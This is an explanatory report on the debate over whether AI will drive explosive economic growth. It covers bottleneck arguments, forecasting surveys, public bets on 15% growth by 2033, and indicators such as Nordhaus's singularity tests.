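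In their survey, Karger and colleagues also found that different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI explained more of the variation in forecasts than different beliefs about how capable AI will become. People within each group disagreed more than the groups did with one another. These findings contradict a popular explanation of the dispute. The economist Tom Cunningham, who has compiled dozens of forecasts and sorted their sources into AI insiders and economists, thinks the two camps mostly agree on the economics and disagree about AI's future capabilities. A survey is better suited to this question than a compilation because everyone can be asked about the same AI. However, the final sample included only 52 AI professionals, and people can imagine quite different machines when they read the same scenario.

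### Why Moll and Imas expect 4–5%

Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

They first ask readers to consider how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich, which sounds like a great deal, takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Growth also cannot jump overnight. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, output would have to grow by about 6% a year for the next ten to double within the 15 years.

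Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory and show that a slightly extended version of Solow's model can produce it. But they object that such models need five things to be true at once.

The first is fast automation across the whole economy, including the parts that are slow to change. Automating a job in every hospital or building site is very different from showing in a demonstration that AI can do it.

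Second, people must keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Baumol's problem recurs here, because as those goods get cheaper, spending may move to messy jobs, services that people value because a person provides them, and things made from scarce physical inputs.

The third assumption is that there will be demand for the extra output. Firms won't invest unless they expect sales, but the growth models in the previous sections simply assume that the economy uses everything it can produce. Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, makes the related point that almost all economic studies of AI are about how much it will raise productivity, and few are about what people will want the higher productivity for.

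The other two assumptions are that AI does not cause cyber incidents large enough to destroy economic value, and that automated research makes technology grow explosively. Moll and Imas add that output statistics may miss part of what people gain from AI, so measured growth could be disappointing even if people's lives improved quickly.

They also suggest that people in AI might expect too much because they extend the rapid change around them to the whole economy, have a motive to believe in it, or find the mathematics appealing. People in AI may well have these biases, but that doesn't show that their forecasts are wrong. Economists who have spent their careers with 2% growth could be making the opposite mistake for similar reasons.

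If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 33%. At 70% each, it would be 17%. But they are not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would also be better at messy jobs and cyber defence. Fast growth also doesn't strictly need all five. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that cheap AI workers could produce 30% growth with technology held fixed, so growth could be fast even if the fifth assumption failed.

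The best reply to Moll and Imas accepts that bottlenecks exist but disputes how much automation it takes to get around them. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the group's model can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI has automated about 50–70%. These results surprised the model's builders.

Such results depend on how quickly AI takes over tasks. In the formula from the bottleneck example, with an elasticity of 0.5, output is proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of tasks left to people. If growth without AI would be 2% a year, doubling output in 15 years requires AI to take over 18% of tasks, and growing 10% a year over the same period requires 43%. Moll and Imas's baseline therefore corresponds to automating about 1% of today's tasks a year, and double-digit growth to automating about 3%. In practice both would require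 more automation, because AI is not unlimited and workers take time to change jobs.

Economists who study past automation expect the slower pace. Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs, so the economy gains from moving tasks to machines. But the tasks people still do are weak links that limit total output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* summarises this work as suggesting that output might be only 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might be detectable after 2100.

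*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes Jones's view that tasks such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night will resist automation for decades. It argues that AI will exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that Jones's own model would then produce much faster growth. Its evidence is the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but those tasks are mostly done on computers, so applying the trend to wiring and nursing is a guess.

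Moll and Imas therefore have the better case for the next few years, when AI still has to spread through ordinary workplaces. But "extremely unlikely" seems too strong over 15 years, because tripling the pace of automation would prove them wrong and nobody can reliably predict that pace.

### Why the argument changes few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to make the two sides agree. In 2022, it asked 89 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 80 AI experts for the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median answer was 5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' median was still 25%.

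Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes this and the follow-up, in which the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them spend 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's views to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still did not converge.

The author, who took the sceptical side in the magazine's 2023 debate, thinks the explanation is simply that the arguments, including those from economic models, are weak. In some of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, for example, growth passes 20% and heads for infinity, while in others it stays normal, depending on the assumptions about AI. A reader who doubted those assumptions has no reason to stop doubting them. People are left with their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI.

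The superforecasters' 2.5% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 39, and the AI experts' 25% to odds of 1 to 3. To bring a superforecaster to the experts' view, new evidence must be 13 times as probable in a world heading for such growth as in one that is not. No growth model is evidence nearly that strong, because people can build such models in either world.

People's starting beliefs depend partly on how much of the long-run growth record they consider. Someone who starts in 1900 sees no acceleration, while someone who starts in 1500 sees a large one. Both choices are reasonable, and most people in this debate have already seen both sets of data, so citing one or the other tends not to settle the disagreement.

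### Betting on 15% growth by 2033

Some of the participants have bet money instead. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that five people agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that US output per person will rise by at least 15% within a year at some time up to the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it.

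Under the bet's terms, output per person in a quarter must be 15% above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier, so that a rebound from a deep recession does not count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. All amounts rise with consumer prices, and the result stands even if the data are later revised.

At odds of four to one, betting on fast growth is attractive to anyone who puts its chance above 20%, and betting against it is attractive to anyone who puts it lower, so the bet does not show that 20% is a consensus. Believers in explosive growth should also ask for better odds, because money would be worth less to them if everyone were getting rich. MacAskill arranged for any winnings to go to charities working on AI safety and similar causes.

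The 15% threshold for growth in output per person is high enough that Moll's side could win even in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Total output grows by 15.4% in that scenario, so output per person would rise by less than 15% if the population grew by more than about 0.35% that year.

By November, EconoTimes was reporting larger stakes for Moll, $80,000 against $20,000, and new supporters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined the side expecting fast growth. Hanson had taken the other side, which is consistent with his own model of growth eras. The model forecasts an economy that doubles in weeks, but most of the start dates he derived for the next era fall after 2060.

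An older bet, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, uses a criterion closer to Davidson's definition. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if, by 1 January 2043, world output or world energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak.

### What the statistics show

World output is growing at an ordinary pace. The IMF forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026, slightly less than in 2025. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 1.75% in the first half of 2026, according to Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), even though business spending on technology equipment and intellectual property rose at double-digit rates.

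National accounts subtract imports, so AI spending on chips and servers made abroad adds little to US output. AI spending therefore accounts for less of American growth than it first seems to. EconoTimes cites a report that it contributed 1.39 percentage points over the four quarters to September 2026, which seems to be most of the growth in that period.

In the growth models, growth accelerates because AI does work that people used to do, which should appear as higher productivity. Investment spending is also a different effect, since building a data centre raises output much as building a hotel does. US productivity has improved, but Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* points out that the improvement began well before most firms used AI. It may instead have come from firms investing in labour-saving technology because workers were scarce.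 In late November, Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, was still waiting for the productivity boom.

In February 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline projections for the first time, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. If the gain fails to arrive, policies that relied on it will cost more than planned.

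Forecasters have expected information technology to speed up growth before. In 2001, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that the US economy could soon routinely grow by more than 3.5% a year. Between 2002 and 2024 it did so only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The Foundation for American Innovation, which checked the figures, also fitted a simple statistical model to growth since late 2020 to judge what would count as a break from the recent trend. Under this model, one quarter of growth at an annualised rate of 5% would be consistent with the trend, but a quarter at 10% would fall outside the range that should contain 99% of results. By that test, growth at the rate Roon forecast for 2027 would not show that anything fundamental had changed, but growth at the rate Musk forecast would.

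### Nordhaus's tests

Output may be a late sign of an acceleration, so earlier signs would be useful. The economist William Nordhaus proposed six in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) and published a revised version in 2021. He defined a singularity as a point after which growth rises rapidly because improvements in computing and AI feed on one another. He thought that reaching one depended above all on how easily information technology could replace other inputs.

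If capital can replace labour easily enough, productivity growth should rise, more of the economy's income should go to the owners of capital, and capital should grow faster than output. Computers and software should also make up a rising share of capital. The remaining tests are whether capital and labour are good substitutes and whether official statistics are missing more productivity growth than before. Productivity growth was slowing, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. According to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, he thought it would not come before 2100.

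The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests for the United States. It keeps three of the six, drops those that are hard to measure or interpret, and adds others such as interest rates and energy use. The theory behind one of the dropped tests, the ratio of capital to output, is unsettled. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, while the Stanford researchers think it should eventually fall because automated capital would produce more and more.

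| Evidence for transformation, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; growth in energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

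The researchers see no decisive evidence of transformation. The two strong results are weaker evidence than the label suggests, because the tracker estimates each indicator's trend up to 2019 but then compares recent values with the trend's level in 2010. An indicator that had been rising steadily for decades can therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise, as these two have.

The supply-chain measures track the feedback loop more directly. For each good, they trace a dollar of spending back through every supplier and calculate what share pays for capital rather than labour. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making machines without any labour, and output could multiply as fast as people chose to invest. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is still below the peak it reached earlier this century.
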